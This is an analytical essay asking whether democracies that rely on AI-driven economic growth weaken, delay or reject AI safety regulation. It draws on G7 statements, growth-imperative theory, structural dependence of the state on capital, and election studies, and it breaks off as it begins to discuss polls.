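# Dependence on AI-led growth and the fate of AI safety rules in democracies

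## The claim, and how to tell whether it is true

An AI safety rule is a duty that a government places on companies that build or sell artificial intelligence, to keep their systems from causing serious harm. It may require them to test new models for dangerous abilities, for example, or to report accidents. Democracies began to debate such rules in earnest in 2023, after ChatGPT made the technology famous. During the same period, many of them began looking to AI for economic growth, and some officials, including David Sacks when he advised President Trump on AI, have argued that their economy can no longer do without it. The question is whether a government that looks to AI for growth weakens, postpones or rejects safety rules to keep that growth coming.

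### The G7's change of tone

The question arises partly from a statement by the Group of Seven (G7), which consists of the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, the United Kingdom and Germany, with the European Union also taking part. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), published that October, the leaders recognised "the need to manage risks" from advanced AI and called on developers to apply a new code of conduct. They had negotiated the code in the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks that Japan started that year. According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, the code's advice included tests for biological threats and checks on whether a model could copy itself.

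Twenty months later, at Kananaskis in Canada, the leaders of the G7 (2025) issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. They promised to speed up the use of AI in government offices and small businesses and to find energy for data centres. Kraus noticed that the word "safety" does not occur in the statement. "Safe" occurs once, in the title of a 2024 plan. The leaders kept the Hiroshima code, but now presented it as a way to win consumer trust and open up markets.

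Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 24 promises about AI from the leaders' 2018 Charlevoix summit and found that 21 dealt with risks. At Kananaskis in 2025 it was 8 of 47, or 17%, and he calls the shift deliberate. The 2018 figure looks too high, because Kirton's own appendix includes promises about lifelong learning, investment and the use of AI by small companies, and he must have counted some of these as risks to reach 21. Kraus reads the same 2018 document as mostly about benefits. The contrast that matters here, between 2023 and 2025, does not depend on the 2018 count.

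Since then the tone has moved partway back. At Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders addressed the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, in a statement about economic growth. They referred the subject to finance ministers, central bank governors and a group of cybersecurity experts. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his foreign counterparts about an organisation to tackle AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The digital ministers met in October, and their chair's statement on frontier AI safety left open the option of a high-level expert group, according to 春夏冬's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026). In November the foreign ministers warned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri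 bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026).

Governments can endorse AI safety without giving up on prosperity. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms the signatories' interest in safe AI and, in the next sentence, calls AI an unprecedented driver of economic progress. So comparing how often governments mention growth and safety is a poor way to predict what they will do.

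It is also a poor guide because the code of 2023 was voluntary, according to the European Commission's *G7 Leaders’ Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), so at Kananaskis there was no binding rule to weaken. Kirton's finding that members kept their AI promises at an average rate of 92% is only limited evidence that the wording of summit statements matters a good deal, because the average rests on four assessments and the promises assessed included retraining workers and sharing research. The G7 statements give reason to suspect that the claim is true, but testing it requires looking at laws.

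### A chain of four links

The suspicion amounts to a chain:

1. A government needs economic growth to keep the public's support.
2. That growth depends on AI.
3. Safety rules reduce the growth from AI, or officials believe that they do.
4. So the safety rules give way.

Each link can fail while the others hold, and it makes a practical difference which one does.

Political scientists say a government has output legitimacy when people accept it because of the results it delivers rather than how it came to office. A government that depends on this acceptance has a political growth imperative, meaning that it needs growth to keep support and stability. (Theories of why states need growth go well beyond elections.) But voters may care less about growth than politicians think, and they may not notice it if output rises but employment doesn't.

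The dependence on AI may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. Spending on data centres counts towards a country's GDP, but statisticians subtract the value of imported chips, which leaves the import-adjusted contribution. Much of the growth that governments talk about has also not happened yet. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares five published scenarios for 2025 to 2050. Four range from modest growth to an "intelligence explosion", and the fifth is human extinction. The paper attributes the differences largely to whether a forecaster expects artificial general intelligence, a system that could do almost any intellectual task a human can. A treasury that already collects tax from AI companies depends on AI in a different sense from one that is counting on an optimistic forecast.

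If officials believe a safety rule, such as a testing requirement, will drive investors away, they may drop it even if it would have cost almost nothing. Better cost estimates could save the rule in that case, but not if the cost were real. Some rules may also add to growth, because people and firms hesitate to use systems they do not trust. The leaders at Kananaskis reasoned this way when they kept the Hiroshima code.

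Finally, a government can believe all of this and still keep the rule, perhaps because it judges that a disaster would lose it more support than a year of slower growth. A rule can also collapse for reasons unrelated to growth, and an observer who looks only at the outcome will wrongly attribute the collapse to the causal chain.

### Two arguments that growth crowds out safety

O'Neill and colleagues, who belong to the post-growth school and reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries, make a broader argument. AI researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues hold that an *economic* alignment problem underlies it. Roughly, they argue that the present economy pursues growth that is no longer tied to human wellbeing or to what the planet can sustain. Companies that develop AI in this economy respond to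 incentives for competition, profit and speed, which conflict with safety. The systems they build will then serve the economy's goal instead of people's. In the worst case, they argue, a very capable system would pursue growth itself and treat human beings as resources.

Their remedies follow from the diagnosis. They want developers to aim for "enough" on several measures at once instead of maximising one, and to favour tools over systems that act on their own. They want governments to cap the energy or computing power that AI may use. They also propose turning the leading laboratories into non-profits, or placing the work under an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

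The part about companies' incentives is plausible, and many people who don't object to growth would agree with it. The step from an economy that pursues growth to an AI system that pursues growth is much weaker. A company in a growing economy can train a model to do many things, and raising GDP is not usually one of them. It is also doubtful that ending the pursuit of growth would end the race, since states have raced to build weapons without aiming to raise economic output. Most importantly for the chain above, the paper makes an argument about an economic system and does not test whether governments that rely more on growth make weaker rules. Its data cover other subjects, such as how fast AI capabilities double and job satisfaction in 417 occupations.

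Evidence about governments comes from Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, dated 2023 to 2026, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They graded each strategy by hand on how strongly it presents AI as a driver of development and how prominent safety is. All fourteen strategies were graded "high" on development. Grades for safety ranged from "high" in Nigeria and Morocco to "low" in six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy and bias, and said little about the concentration of power or the risks of more capable systems. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that risk generally takes "a subordinate position".

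The grades raise a problem for that conclusion. If every strategy scores "high" on development, that emphasis cannot explain why safety scores differ so much. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy and also has a formal framework for assessing AI risks, so something other than an emphasis on development must separate it from Senegal.

Iluobe and Selvan find it incomplete to explain safety as a luxury that governments put off when they are short of money for hospitals and power lines. They point out that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already doing harm in Africa, and that large technology firms help decide which issues reach the agenda. They also acknowledge that strategy documents show governments' priorities but little about what governments carry out. Their evidence is further limited for the present question because several of these states are not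 democracies, and because giving a risk little attention from the outset is different from giving up a rule that already exists or that legislators have proposed.

### What counts as subordination

Subordination here means weakening, delaying or declining to adopt a safety rule for the sake of growth when the assessment of the risk has not changed. If new tests show that a danger is smaller than regulators feared, relaxing the rule is competent regulation and does not count as subordination.

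Subordination also differs from ordinary balancing. Every safety rule costs something, and no government adopts all the rules it could. A government that balances compares a particular rule's cost with the harm it would prevent. If a test turns out to cost ten times as much as expected, the government may reasonably ask for a cheaper one. Under subordination, officials treat the size of the AI industry, or its share of national growth, as an answer to any rule, whatever the rule costs. But the industry's size doesn't show that a particular rule is too expensive, since a trillion-dollar industry may still be able to afford a million-dollar report.

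Governments also repeal rules because the rules are bad. Suppose a developer must report the same accident to two agencies on two different forms. Merging the forms reduces work without reducing protection. Extending the reporting deadline from three days to sixty does reduce protection, because the regulator may not learn of the danger for two months. Officials have an obvious motive to describe both changes as simplification, so each should be judged by whether it reduces protection.

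We can use the definition to tell whether subordination has happened, but not whether it is a mistake. Someone who thinks the risks are small and the growth is large may welcome it.

How much a government has given up depends on the kind of rule. From the mildest to the strictest, the main types are:

1. Disclosure. A developer must publish how it assesses and manages the dangers of its models. It can release whatever it likes.
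2. Incident reporting. A developer must tell the authorities when something has gone seriously wrong. The duty begins after the event.
3. Pre-release testing. Someone, either the developer or an outside body, must examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users get it. This can cost time as well as money.
4. A power to stop a release. Officials may forbid a developer to offer a model, or order it to withdraw one.
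5. A pause. Developers must stop building or training models of a certain kind altogether, for a fixed period or until they meet some condition.

Any of these can be voluntary or binding, and making a binding one voluntary weakens it even if its content stays the same.

The stricter types also occur in practice. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend two frontier models. Anthropic had launched them three days earlier, and it shut them down worldwide. This seems to conflict with the idea that a country with a large stake in AI will never hold a product back. But the stated reason was national security, and Anthropic said the government had demanded that foreigners have no access, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover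 tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). A state may be willing to give up revenue to keep a technology from other countries but unwilling to do so to protect its own public from an accident.

### Four questions for each case

The claim can be tested against seven cases. Three come from climate policy, where governments have argued for decades about the cost of preventing harm: the United States and the Kyoto Protocol, Canada's carbon charge on consumers, and Britain's Climate Change Act. The other four are United States federal AI policy, the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, Britain's postponed AI law, and the European Union's AI Act. The same four questions apply to all seven.

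*How much growth, employment or revenue depends on the regulated activity?* The figure should include only the activity that the rule regulates. A law for the few companies that train frontier models does not put at risk the output of every firm that uses a chatbot. If the amount is small and the rule was dropped anyway, dependence is unlikely to be the cause, unless officials believed the amount was large.

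*Did officials give growth as their reason?* The obvious evidence is speeches, veto messages and official cost estimates, but these can make growth look more or less important than it was. A minister who has given in to a company will prefer to talk about jobs, while one who is worried about growth may talk about "readiness" or "clarity". Statements deserve more weight if they were made before the decision or to an audience that did not want to hear them.

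*Which rule was weakened, and by how much?* A legislature that replaces mandatory testing with disclosure has moved two steps down the list above. One that delays a rule for a year has moved less, provided the delay isn't extended. What stayed in force matters just as much.

Other explanations may fit as well as growth does. Four come up repeatedly, and Kraus's account of the G7's change of tone includes a version of each.

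Rivalry between states is one alternative explanation. Kraus describes how the release of DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese model, in January 2025 heightened the sense in Washington of a race with China. A government worried about a rival should accept a rule that also binds the rival, but one worried about growth would still object to the lost output.

Opposition to AI safety rules may instead be ideological. Kraus writes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. People who think so will oppose even rules that cost nothing. If ideology is the cause, we should expect policy to change when the governing party changes, even if the economy does not.

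Many governments also lack power over foreign firms. If the leading developers are American, another country's safety law may be hard to enforce and may provoke the US government. In February 2025, President Trump ordered plans for tariffs against countries whose digital rules harm American companies. Bitter interprets the suspension of Anthropic's models as showing how much the other G7 members depend on decisions made in the United States. A government in that position might decline to legislate for reasons unrelated to growth.

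Lobbying is the hardest explanation to separate from growth, because lobbyists use growth as an argument. Kraus gives the example of France, which proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models but about eighteen months later, in late 2023, joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was warning that compliance costs could kill the company. President Macron had been courting start-ups since 2017, and the three governments wrote of a global race in AI. The reversal came a year before Trump's re-election, so it cannot be explained by American pressure of the kind Kraus describes for 2025, but growth, rivalry and lobbying by a well-connected company are all possible explanations.

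## Why a state may be unable to do without growth

The chain starts with a government that needs economic growth. Ministers often treat this need as too obvious to argue for, but "need" can mean several things, which differ in what happens when growth stops.

*Fear of stagnation* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2017) reviews the main theories of why economies have to grow and strictly defines a growth imperative. A person, firm or state faces one if outside conditions force it to keep increasing its economic efforts or suffer consequences that threaten its existence. For example, a printing firm whose competitors buy faster presses has to buy one too, or it will go bankrupt. A growth driver is weaker because it encourages growth without penalising its absence. People who buy a bigger car to impress their neighbours add to GDP, but the neighbours can still get to work in their old cars.

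Growth dependence falls between the two. A system depends on growth if it cannot keep performing a function that people need, such as paying pensions, when growth is low or zero. The system may survive. A pension scheme that halves its payments in a stagnant economy still exists, but it no longer provides what its pensioners need.

Some popular theories fail the strict standard. Many critics of the monetary system believe that interest on debt forces economies to grow. Richters and Siemoneit answer that lenders can spend the interest they receive, which lets borrowers earn it back. This breaks down only if savers accumulate money without limit. The profit motive doesn't force growth either, since a company's owners can take out the whole profit every year and live on it while the company stays the same size. Richters and Siemoneit argue that new technology does force firms to grow, because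 a firm that doesn't invest loses its customers to rivals that have replaced expensive workers with cheap machines and energy. They argue that new technology also makes the state need growth, because it causes unemployment.

Many economists deny that there is any compulsion to grow. Richters and Siemoneit (2019) note in *Wachstumszwang*, a German overview of the debate, that in standard growth theory people choose between consuming now and later, and an economy grows because they chose to save.

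### Public finance as a test case

Anyone who claims that a system depends on growth has to specify the system, the measure of growth, what counts as having or lacking growth, and the functions the system must keep up. Changing any of these can change whether the system depends on growth, as public finance shows.

A government may need growth to provide adequate public services while obeying a legal debt limit, such as the European Union's limit of 60% of GDP. To test this, we can compare its spending, revenue and debt in two cases: one where nominal GDP (output at current prices, not adjusted for inflation) keeps growing at 3% a year, and one where its growth averages zero over a decade.

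Suppose taxes cover all spending except interest, and the government borrows to pay the interest. If *d* is debt as a share of GDP, *i* the interest rate and *g* the growth rate, next year's debt share is *d* × (1 + *i*) / (1 + *g*). At 3% interest and 3% growth, a debt of 60% stays at 60%. If growth falls to zero and interest stays at 3%, the debt reaches about 81% after ten years. To hold it at 60%, the government would have to find 1.8% of GDP every year by raising taxes or cutting services. On this definition, then, public finance depends on growth.

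But the growth here is nominal, so it includes inflation. With 2% inflation and no growth in real output, the debt share rises only to about 66%. If the legislature repeals the debt limit, the rising share breaks no law, and the government can keep borrowing for as long as people will lend to it.

Under a broader definition, growth means growth in real GDP, and the government must keep inflation low and taxes acceptable as well as provide services. An ageing population then makes the state dependent on growth even without a debt limit, because care and pensions cost more each year. Unless real output grows, the government must raise taxes, cut other spending or let the extra spending push up prices.

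Japan and Italy show how much a slow-growing state's ability to carry debt depends on its institutions. *Sustaining power through economic growth* (Driouich and Kallis, 2025) compares the two countries, which grew by only 0.8% and 0.7% a year between 1990 and 2022 and borrowed heavily to pay for ageing populations. Japan's public debt rose from 63% to 257% of GDP, and Italy's from 102% to 141%. Yet in May 2024 the rating agency Standard & Poor's rated Japan's debt safer than Italy's. Driouich and Kallis attribute this mainly to the central banks. The Bank of Japan held about half of the government's bonds, whereas Italy relies on the European Central Bank, whose board members disagree about how far to help member states borrow cheaply.

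Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and Japan's arrangement has faced a harder test since the Bank of Japan began to raise interest rates in 2024. Still, Japan's public social spending more than doubled over three decades of very little growth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every rich state must grow or fail.

The sudden end of a boom is a separate problem from dependence on growth. Share prices fall, firms that borrowed in the expectation of growth go bankrupt, and unemployment jumps. If the system works again once people have adjusted, it was vulnerable to a shock but did not depend on growth. A country full of half-built data centres could suffer badly from the end of an AI boom and still be able to do without AI.

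### Fewer hours for the same output

The best-known mechanism starts with productivity. If workers produce more per hour each year, employers need fewer hours for the same output. Total hours worked equal output divided by output per hour, so if productivity grows by 2% a year and output does not grow at all, hours after *t* years are 1/1.02^*t* of what they were:

| Years | Output | Output per hour | Hours worked |
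|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 102.0 | 98.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 110.4 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 121.9 | 82.0 |
| 20 | 100 | 148.6 | 67.3 |

If output per hour rises by 2% a year and total output does not grow, a country with 100 million workers and an unchanged working week would lose about 2 million jobs in the first year and 18 million over ten years. Output has to grow by 2% a year to keep everyone at work. At 1% growth, total hours worked still fall by almost 1% a year.

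This is an extreme case. Productivity growth usually slows in a stagnant economy, because firms that expect no new customers buy less new equipment. People also move into work such as nursing, where output per hour rises slowly. If the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year, as it may in an ageing country, the number without work after ten years is 13 million instead of 18 million. This helps explain how Japan could stagnate for so long without mass unemployment. Still, economists have repeatedly found that unemployment tends to rise when growth falls to zero, a pattern known as Okun's law.

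### Taxes on work, and promises to the old

Governments take much of their revenue from wages, and they pay benefits to people who lose their jobs. Suppose a worker pays €14,000 a year in tax and social insurance contributions, and would receive €16,000 a year in benefits if she were unemployed. If a machine replaces her and she stays unemployed, the state is €30,000 a year worse off. For 2 million such workers, the loss is €60 billion a year. The state recovers some of this by taxing the employer's higher profits, but governments generally raise far less from profits than from wages.

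Pension costs also rise without any new policy as a population ages. In a pay-as-you-go scheme, today's workers pay for today's pensions. If three workers support each pensioner, every worker earns 100 and a pension is 45, each worker pays in 15 and keeps 85. If the population ages until only two workers support each pensioner, each pays 22.5 and keeps 77.5. But if wages have meanwhile risen to 110, each worker keeps 87.5 after paying the same 22.5. The government can then pay the promised pensions while workers keep more than before. Without growth, it has to cut pensions or leave workers with less.

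Richters and Siemoneit cite the economist Raghuram Rajan, who argues that politicians have made social security promises that only growth can fulfil. Funds that invest contributions and guarantee a return face a similar problem, because they need someone to keep earning that return. Health care costs rise too, because people live longer and medicine can do more for them.

### Growth in place of redistribution

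Growth also helps governments avoid an argument about who should have what. It lets them give more to the poor without taking from anyone else, which they cannot do when national income is constant. In 1972 the economist Henry Wallich called growth "a substitute for equality of income", and Richters and Siemoneit show that Western governments had been using it as one since the 1950s.

Driouich and Kallis describe the bargain that employers and unions in much of the West struck after the Second World War. Unions accepted management's control of the workplace and monotonous, divided-up tasks. In return, wages rose regularly with productivity and prices, and the state expanded welfare. Growth paid for both for about thirty years. Productivity growth slowed from the end of the 1960s, but wages kept rising as agreed, which reduced profits and added to inflation.

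The settlement that replaced this one needed less growth. Governments liberalised labour markets, unions lost strength, and wages stopped rising in line with productivity. Profits recovered without a return to post-war growth rates because workers, the weaker party to the old bargain, received a smaller share of national income. Slow growth had made that bargain impossible to keep, but the economy could still run without it.

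### Investors who hold back

In market economies private owners decide most investment, and a government cannot simply order them to build factories. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made this point central to *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that business executives' decisions about jobs and production matter to the public as much as many government decisions do, so officials have to offer executives inducements. He also thought that business depends on government, and a review in The New York Review of Books highlights his rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority.

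In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, an essay of the same year that Jacobin republished in 2020, the sociologist Fred Block explained why business might not even have to ask. He argues that officials need a healthy economy for tax revenue and public support. Investors look after their own money, and if a policy makes enough of them nervous, they invest less and unemployment rises, without anyone having to conspire. The government then drops the policy or gets voted out.

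Two German theorists connected this to the state's own survival. Claus Offe stressed that the state depends on taxes from an economy it mostly does not run, so officials protect private investment out of self-interest. Jürgen Habermas argued in *Legitimation Crisis* (1975) that once a government takes responsibility for managing the economy, citizens blame it for economic failure. In this most pessimistic form of the argument from output legitimacy, a slump threatens public acceptance of the state as well as household incomes.

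Block's mechanism differs from lobbying, although both end with a government giving way. It works through the confidence of investors in general. A testing requirement for a few frontier developers would therefore set it off only if those developers accounted for a large share of the country's investment, or if other investors took the rule as a sign of worse to come. Block made exceptions for wars, depressions and periods of reconstruction, when officials can more safely ignore business confidence. Lindblom observed that governments can make up for strict regulation with financial favours, so a minister who wants both safety tests and investment could pay for the tests.

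Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked for the effect in data from 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984. Where business investment was low, governments reduced the tax burden on companies, and they reduced it more during economic crises. This fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that governments cut taxes in a slump because economists advise them to, whether or not they fear investors. A tax cut also pleases investors much more directly than a weaker safety rule does, so we would need further evidence to apply the result to regulation.

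### When a tax leaves investment alone

The theory assumes that taking money from the owners of capital makes them invest less. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) concludes from a formal model that this is false once the policy is in place. With the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners.

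A tax that exempts reinvested profit can raise revenue without making investment less attractive. Suppose a company can invest 100 this year and get back 110 next year, a return of 10%. The government taxes profits at 40% but lets the company deduct the whole investment at once. The deduction saves the company 40 in tax, so it puts up only 60 of its own money. Next year it pays 44 in tax, which is 40% of the 110, and keeps 66. That is still a 10% return on its 60, and the government still collects money from owners who take profits out to spend.

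This may not hold if the government announces the tax a year before introducing it. A company that invests in the meantime gets no deduction, because there is no tax yet, but it will pay tax on the proceeds. If it puts in 100 and gets back only 66 after tax, it will sensibly wait. In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, too, policies that would not reduce investment once in force do reduce it while people anticipate them, so to that extent the state does depend on capital.

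They studied redistribution, and a safety rule is not a tax on profits. But their result suggests asking of any AI law whether investors fear the rule itself or the wait for it. If investors fear the wait, a government that postpones the law to reassure them may prolong the damage. If they fear the rule's own costs, delay helps them for as long as it lasts.

### Jobs rather than growth

Richters and Siemoneit themselves raise a more fundamental objection. After reviewing the state's revenues and obligations, they conclude that states seem to depend on full employment and may not depend on growth as such. Each person who returns to work stops drawing benefits, starts paying contributions and keeps up her skills, and most policies to promote growth are justified by the jobs they will create. Even with full employment, a country can run short of money for pensions and nursing care, where ageing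 raises costs, and for health care, where medical progress raises them further.

They add that full employment "seems to be feasible only by economic growth". *Growth imperatives* (Richters and Siemoneit, 2019) similarly concludes that states "must" foster growth because technology keeps putting people out of work and society needs them in work. The paper itself puts "must" in quotation marks, and rightly so, because if there is another way to keep people employed, growth is only the most convenient way.

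The most obvious proposal is a shorter working week. In the example above, employers could cut the week from 40 hours to just under 33 over ten years without dismissing anyone. If hourly pay rose with productivity, weekly pay and the income that the state taxes would stay the same. Other proposals include a public job guarantee, and taxes on energy and raw materials that would give companies a reason to use less of those instead of less labour.

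Richters and Siemoneit doubt that sharing out the work would be enough. Workers aren't interchangeable, so a surplus of translators doesn't relieve a shortage of nurses. Productivity also rises faster in some industries than in others, and an industry where it barely rises can't cut hours at full pay without losing money. Driouich and Kallis think that a competitive economy without growth would need protection from foreign competitors and limits on moving capital abroad. That is a lot to ask of an ordinary democratic government. Full employment without growth may therefore be possible in principle but out of reach for a finance minister with an election in two years. This supports the chain nearly as well as a true imperative would, since the minister will act the same way.

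The official account of growth policy can also be wrong about jobs. Richters and Siemoneit point out that governments promote new technology to create employment, although the same technology causes much of the unemployment. A new machine may create jobs in the industry that makes it, but the industry that buys it uses it to employ fewer people.

### Who it is that needs the growth

Driouich and Kallis object to talk of what "the system" needs. Their "realist" approach treats an economy as a struggle between groups with opposed interests, and its institutions as the result of compromises between them. Growth dependence exists when growth is necessary to keep a particular balance of power stable. The pension scheme discussed earlier, for example, needs growth if the government cannot tax capital more heavily, perhaps because owners would move their money abroad. With capital controls and cheap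 public borrowing, the scheme could pay the same pensions without growth. On this view, the pensioners' apparent need for growth comes partly from the owners' freedom to move their money abroad.

Unlike the other theories, this one explains why governments faced with unemployment so often choose growth over shorter hours or higher taxes on wealth. Of these remedies, growth requires powerful groups to give up the least. The theory also explains why a large employer can get its way by threatening to cut jobs, since the state needs those jobs. Lobbying and dependence can therefore operate together.

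The approach is less helpful for predicting what governments will do next. Driouich and Kallis say that the role of growth in a compromise becomes visible only after growth has faltered. They also believe that capitalism cannot do without growth forever, but they allow that institutions may put off the crisis for a "(potentially very) long time", which makes the belief almost impossible to refute. A need with a political origin can also be real, since a pensioner who loses a third of her income is poorer no matter who designed the pension scheme.

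If governments pursue growth more because companies influence them than because the state needs it, they are likely to weaken safety rules for well-connected companies even when few jobs and little revenue are at stake.

### Growth that brings few jobs

If states need employment more than output, the kind of growth they get matters. Jobless growth, meaning rising output with little or no rise in employment, takes few people off benefits and adds little to the contributions that pay for pensions. AI could produce this kind of growth, though whether it is already doing so has to be checked against employment figures.

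A boom could reduce the total hours people work if productivity grows faster than output. If AI raises productivity growth from 2% to 4% a year, but output growth rises only from 2% to 3%, working hours go from holding steady to falling by about 1% a year. A government that had weakened a safety rule to get this growth "for the jobs" would have been mistaken about its effect on employment, even if every GDP forecast came true.

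A state might still want the revenue from AI-led growth. It can fund itself with taxes on profits, shares and high salaries instead of ordinary wages, as California partly does. But then its budget depends on a few companies and the stock market, and it must pass the revenue on to people who no longer earn enough. Growth was supposed to make this redistribution unnecessary, and the companies paying for it would be in a strong position to negotiate the terms.

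## Whether voters reward growth, and growth from AI

A finance minister who puts growth first before an election assumes that voters will reward the government for it. The idea of output legitimacy rests on a bigger assumption, that good results also make people more willing to accept a government's authority. In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific support, the satisfaction people feel when a political system gives them what they want, and diffuse support, an attachment to the system for its own sake that can outlast years of bad results. A voter who blames the president for a recession may vote against him and still want to live in a democracy.

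The claim about AI rules doesn't require growth to hold democracy together. It would be enough if ministers expected to lose office without it.

### What a percentage point of growth is worth

The Yale economist Ray Fair published an equation in 1978 that predicts American presidential elections from the state of the economy, and he still uses a version of it. It ignores opinion polls. It predicts how the votes for the two main parties will divide, using three economic measures and some adjustments, such as one for how long a party has held the White House. PollyVote's *Fair’s presidential vote equation* gives the weights. The president's party:

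- gains 0.67 percentage points of the vote for each point of growth in real GDP per person during the first three quarters of the election year;
- gains 0.79 points for each "strong" quarter among the 15 before the election, meaning one in which GDP per person grew at an annual rate above 3.2%;
- loses 0.72 points for each point of inflation over the same 15 quarters.

If a testing requirement for AI models took 0.1 percentage points off growth in an election year, which would be a lot for a rule that covers a handful of companies, the president's party would lose 0.07 points of the vote. If the whole AI boom ended, taking a full point off election-year growth and turning four strong quarters into ordinary ones, the party would lose 0.67 + 4 × 0.79, or about 3.8 points, more than enough to decide a close election. By this equation, a president has good reason to fear the end of the boom and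 almost no reason to fear a modest rule, though officials may not be able to tell the two apart.

The equation also counts only growth that has already happened. A productivity boom that economists forecast for the 2030s wins no votes in 2028, but building data centres counts as growth immediately. Inflation can cancel the benefit. If a boom added a point to growth in the election year and a point to inflation throughout the term, the president's party would lose slightly more votes from the inflation than it gained from the growth.

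In 2024 Fair's final forecast gave the Democrats 49.5% of the two-party vote, and they got 49.3%. That error was smaller than usual for the equation, whose standard error is about 3 points. Fair says growth helped the Democrats, inflation hurt them, and they would probably have won if inflation had been much lower. The same economic measures have smaller effects on votes for the House of Representatives. There have also been few presidential elections to learn from. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on The Economist's 2024 forecast, found that the economy seemed to matter only when the president was running again, and that it mattered less than it used to because fewer voters now switch parties.

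### Slow growth and sudden crashes

Some losses of growth have political effects of their own, which Fair's equation doesn't capture because it treats a loss as the opposite of an equal gain. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, compared recessions that came with a systemic banking crisis to ordinary recessions in 20 rich countries, using the results of 827 parliamentary elections between 1870 and 2014. To check that banking crises weren't simply worse recessions, they also looked at recessions without a banking crisis that were deeper than the average recession with one.

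Five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote was about 30% higher than before, so a party with 10% would have risen to about 13%. The increase was about 8% after an ordinary recession and about 12% after a deep recession without a banking crisis, though the 12% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Since 1950, the vote share of governing parties has fallen by about 9% in the second year after the start of a banking-crisis recession and has barely changed after an ordinary one. In deep recessions without a banking crisis, it rose for a while, as if voters had rallied behind the government. Most of these effects disappeared within ten years.

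Funke and colleagues record the vote share of whichever parties govern after an election, including a new government that has just defeated the old one. Their figures therefore show how hard a country becomes to govern, but not whether voters punished the party that was in charge when the recession began. So this result doesn't establish that voters forgive ordinary recessions, and it doesn't contradict Fair.

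A safety rule that slowed AI investment would not cause anything like a banking crisis. Even a collapse in AI companies' share prices would not count as one in this study unless banks were also failing, which would depend on how much lenders had put into data centres. A government afraid of this kind of upheaval would do better to monitor bank lending than to drop a testing requirement.

However, they also suggest, without testing it, that voters may excuse a slump caused by an oil shock or a war but blame politicians for a preventable banking crisis. If they are right, voters might also blame the government for a slump they could trace to its own AI law, and a cautious minister would have some reason to avoid even a small risk of one.

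### Dissatisfaction without loss of faith

*Effective Government and Evaluations of Democracy* (Claassen and Magalhães, 2021) tests whether bad results damage democracy itself. It combines surveys from 91 democracies between 1988 and 2018 and compares each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries could not distort the result. It tracks two attitudes that correspond roughly to Easton's: satisfaction "with the way democracy works" and support for democracy, which surveys measure by asking whether people think democracy is desirable and whether they would prefer an undemocratic alternative.

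Growth raised satisfaction but had no detectable effect on support for democracy, even after allowing for the fact that satisfied citizens become slightly more supportive. When a country's growth rate rose by five percentage points, satisfaction climbed slowly and peaked 13 years later, a tenth of a standard deviation above where it started. That is a small effect, given that five points is more than the entire growth rate of most rich countries. If the effect scales down in proportion, half a point of extra growth from AI would raise satisfaction by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

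Violent crime was more damaging. A typical increase in deaths from violence lowered satisfaction by 0.13 standard deviations after a little more than a decade, and it also lowered support for democracy. Claassen and Magalhães suggest that violence challenges the state's authority in a way that a recession does not. If they are right, a government worried about its legitimacy has a reason, apart from the effect on GDP, to regulate technology that could help criminals or terrorists.

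The results count against Habermas's fear that a slump threatens the state itself. Satisfaction did fall sharply in Greece and Spain after 2008, and Claassen and Magalhães accept that a downturn may help end a democracy in other ways, such as by threatening the interests of powerful elites. But elections let people replace a government that has failed them, which seems to protect the system while putting the politicians in office at risk.

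Claassen and Magalhães found no separate effect of unemployment on either attitude, which complicates the view that states need jobs more than growth. States may therefore need full employment more because it affects public finances and voters' judgement of particular governments than because unemployment threatens democracy.

### What people say they want from AI

Politicians who promote AI know that many voters dislike it. In May 2026 David Sacks, by then a former Trump adviser, wrote, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is," as Bove reported in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026). This reasoning is reasonable, since voters can like the growth an industry brings without liking the industry. But it assumes that they notice the growth and will blame the government if it disappears.

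Several American polls have asked people to choose between safety and speed:

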